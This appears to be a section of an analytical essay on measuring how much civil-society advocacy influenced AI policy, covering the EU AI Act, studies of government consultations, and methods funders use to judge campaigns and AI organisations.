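Credit is harder to assign when several organisations make the same demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) covered ten subjects, including manipulation, whistleblowers and a right of complaint. The final law includes provisions on all three. But Computer Weekly reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute also proposed a right of complaint in March 2022, along with a right to collective action. If each organisation counts the same clause as its own achievement, adding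 up their claims overstates their combined influence.

Rights groups cared most about surveillance. *Towards Civil Strategization of AI in Germany* (Jones, 2022) reports that on 30 November 2021, 119 organisations led by EDRi called on the EU to put fundamental rights first. Many of them wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and similar identification in public places, and opposed a general exemption for national security. CDT's Brussels office worked on the same issues. Because so many groups made these demands together, crediting CDT with a share of the result would require evidence that it alone supplied an argument or amendment.

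| Issue | Commission's proposal, 2021 | What campaigners wanted | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | No specific duties | Duties on developers before release | Duties on developers, stricter for the most capable models |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Ban with exceptions | Complete ban | Ban with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | Mostly a duty to inform people | Ban | Ban at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
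| National security | Exemption for military uses only | No general exemption | Exemption for military, defence and national security uses |
| Right of complaint | None | Right to complain, alone or collectively | Right to complain to a national authority |

How well the rights groups did on facial recognition depends on which text is used as the baseline. The Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban without exceptions on live identification, and negotiators then restored exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. The groups clearly lost ground compared with the Parliament's text, but ended roughly where they had started compared with the Commission's proposal. On national security, they ended further from their aim than they began, though the exemptions might have been even wider without them.

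*Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, by the global civil-society alliance CIVICUS, describes the EU AI Act's exceptions for defence, law enforcement and migration as "major loopholes". CIVICUS says that a coalition of 150 groups worked on the Act and then had to defend it. In November 2025, under pressure from the technology industry and the Trump administration, the European Commission proposed to weaken some safeguards and delay some provisions, including the high-risk requirements, by up to 16 months. An attainment score calculated in 2024 would give full credit for rules that had yet to take effect.

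### Studies of participation

Several studies ask how governments involve civil society in decisions about AI. Most of them measure access, or how participants felt about it.

For *Beyond Code* (2024), a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ki, Long and colleagues studied the AI Act and a treaty on AI and human rights negotiated at the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. They approached 17 organisations and interviewed six, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Interviewees said that informal contact mattered more than official meetings, and that small groups could not afford to be in Brussels as often as companies. One compared some consultations to a box-ticking exercise.

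Six interviews are enough to identify problems but too few to show how common they are. The eleven organisations that did not take part may have had better or worse experiences. Ki and colleagues also conclude that groups can still influence policy through public pressure. This is plausible, but interviews about perceptions cannot establish it, since a group may feel ignored even though officials used its draft without saying so.

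Older evidence supports the same conclusion. WISERD's *Civil society perspectives on AI in the EU* describes an analysis of 400 papers that governments, public agencies, companies and non-governmental organisations sent to the Commission about its AI white paper. The researchers found signs that civil society felt marginalised. The white paper came out in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the Act, so these responses show what groups feared at the start but not how successful they were later.

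Jones's study of Germany comes closer to measuring influence. He listed the civil-society organisations that worked on AI, collected their published positions and looked for the same themes in the national AI strategy of 2018, an interim report and the 2020 update. He also interviewed three people from organisations that had taken part in the consultations. His method resembles preference attainment, with interviews to help explain the matches.

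Thematic overlap is weak evidence of influence, because a government and a charity can both write about ethics without either having read the other. Jones's account of the process is more informative. Groups lacked money, staff and technical knowledge, ministries competed with one another, and officials planned the consultations badly. The online consultation ended on 30 September 2018 and the government published its strategy on 15 November, which left less than seven weeks to read the responses and change the text.

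A similar comparison of dates makes Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, worth reading alongside Jones. They examined public consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia:

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 510, of which 447 were public | 326 | 73 |
| Share from non-profits | About 14% of public responses | 5% | 4% |
| Time to respond | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |

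Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and used them to refine the document. But they found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes that came from the public. Comparing a draft with the final text is a simple form of process tracing and provides better evidence than the ministry's assurance.

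Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which published a report linking public concerns to planned measures and set up a temporary group of experts. They write that in the report, the government addressed specific suggestions from an insurance association, a software company and an anonymous individual. It is unclear whether Australia would have appointed the experts anyway. The study also provides little evidence about non-profits in particular, since most of the responses came from elsewhere.

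CIVICUS surveyed its members about whether they try to influence AI, and reports 293 responses. Only 17% of respondents, or about 50 organisations, said they sought to affect how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half did no such work. The main obstacles included lack of money and expertise, and 45% mentioned secrecy about when and how AI systems are in use. Members interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, in which case the share among all members is lower than 17%.

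CIVICUS also provides an example of why self-reported success needs checking. Its *AI and Civil Society* says that campaigners "have been successful in advocating for a ban on fully autonomous weapons" in the UN talks on conventional weapons. No such ban exists, and the talks ended in November 2026 without even a mandate to negotiate one. Winning over many governments, as the campaigners have done, is an achievement, but a reader could easily take the quoted sentence to mean that they had secured a treaty.

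The widest survey is *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions looked for public evidence of AI policies and civil-society activity between November 2023 and September 2025, and assessed 615 civil-society initiatives. Of the 135 countries and jurisdictions, 73 had a national AI policy, and governments had consulted civil-society organisations on 37 of these policies. Only 25 policies provided for continuing participation or oversight.

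Each country's evidence went through several rounds of review, which makes the index more reliable than a survey of opinions. However, the summary counts 36 countries with working mechanisms for civil-society participation, while the main text counts 40. The index's methods document, also called *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), warns against comparing overall scores with those of the 2024 edition. For civil society, it allows the editions to be compared only on whether researchers found at least one initiative on a subject, so a country where activity grew from one small workshop to 20 national campaigns would show no change.

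The larger limitation is that the index counts initiatives and opportunities to take part, not their effect on policy. A government can consult 50 organisations and ignore them all, or adopt a group's proposal without consulting it. A study of influence could compare the drafts and final texts of the 37 policies on which governments consulted civil society, then look for similar changes in the other 36.

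### Campaigns or organisations

Even a good study of one decision may be a poor guide to an organisation's worth. In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued that funders should put less effort into judging campaigns and more into judging the people who run them.

Teles and Schmitt's main example compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health-care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and local organising, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of a limit on carbon emissions had a former vice-president, an Oscar-winning film and the backing of many large companies, but their bill never reached a vote in the Senate. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mainly luck. If so, a funder who copied the health campaign's methods and avoided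 the climate campaign's would have learned the wrong lesson from both.

Teles and Schmitt also doubt that interim goals are a good guide. An early victory can mobilise opponents, and a minor law can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. They therefore recommend assessing whether an organisation can notice and respond to political changes. They would judge a funder's grants together, over as long a period as possible, and check whether the policies last.

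California's AI bills support this argument. An evaluator who judged the campaign for SB 1047 just after the veto would have called it a failure, but two of the bill's sponsors helped pass SB 53 a year later.

Teles and Schmitt also want funders to count an organisation's benefits to others. An organisation that trains young researchers and keeps losing them to better-known employers may look unstable, even though the field gains. The researchers' work there would appear in the employers' output figures, with no credit to the organisation that trained them.

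The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the evaluator's judgement. Teles and Schmitt say that a good evaluator needs deep political knowledge and "strong networks of trust" among the main participants. Such networks are easy to find in AI safety, where funders and grantees are often old friends, but these ties may also bias the evaluation. An evaluator who likes an organisation can attribute its defeats to bad luck and its victories to skill. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* partly addresses this with a list of nine conditions to check before funding a campaign, such as effective champions and good timing. The list is meant to support expert judgement, and it at least requires an evaluator to say which conditions are missing.

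### What donors get for their money

Donors have to decide before any of this evidence exists, so some of them estimate how much a campaign raises the chance of a result. Suppose a campaign costs $8 million, the most that FLI said it could spend on its "Protect What's Human" adverts, and raises the chance that a particular law will pass by one percentage point. The cost per expected law is:

$8 million ÷ 0.01 = $800 million

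If the campaign raises the chance by ten points, the cost is:

$8 million ÷ 0.10 = $80 million

A donor who thinks the law is worth $200 million should fund the campaign in the second case but not the first. The campaign breaks even if it raises the law's chance of passing by four percentage points. If the law has only a 50% chance of surviving later amendments, the campaign has to add eight points.

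The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can say with much confidence whether a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing by one percentage point or ten. Past results help very little. If one bill in five passes without a campaign, researchers would need about 25,000 comparable bills with a campaign and 25,000 without to detect a one-point effect reliably. For a ten-point effect they would need about 300 of each, still far more than the number of major AI bills. Donors therefore rely on political judgement, and use the calculation mainly to see how much the result depends on that judgement.

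A numerical estimate of a campaign's effect is still useful for comparing opinions. Two advisers who disagree about whether a campaign is "promising" may find that one expects an effect of half a percentage point and the other expects five. They can then discuss their reasons, such as how many legislators are undecided and whether adverts have ever changed the minds of similar legislators.

Charity evaluators seldom assess the influence of AI organisations. Charity Navigator, a large American rating service, relies mainly on tax returns, governance information and charities' own reports. A high rating can reassure a donor that a group keeps proper accounts and has an independent board, but it cannot show whether the group changed a clause in a law.

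GiveWell is best known for estimating how many lives a donation can save, for example by paying for malaria nets. In 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky reviewed the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and advised against donating to it. He found its arguments about AI unconvincing and saw too few achievements or endorsements from outside experts. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, later became one of the institute's main funders, partly because an outside researcher had praised one of its papers. Both decisions were based on expert opinion of the institute's ideas and research rather than on a measured effect.

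Individual donors have published more detailed comparisons. One, writing as Larks, reviewed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021, reading much of their research and checking how long their savings would last. In 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz published a long list of recommended non-profits, drawing on grant applications he had read as an adviser to a fund that distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money. These reviews suit research groups better than campaigners, because a reader can judge a paper from its text, but the most important part of a lobbying campaign may be an unrecorded conversation.

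Evaluators could learn more about campaigning organisations by asking them to record privately, before each vote, the chance that a bill will pass with their campaign and the chance without it. After 30 or 40 votes, an evaluator could check whether bills given a 60% chance with the campaign had passed about 60% of the time. The forecasts without the campaign could not be tested, but there would be little reason to trust them if the organisation's other forecasts were regularly wrong.
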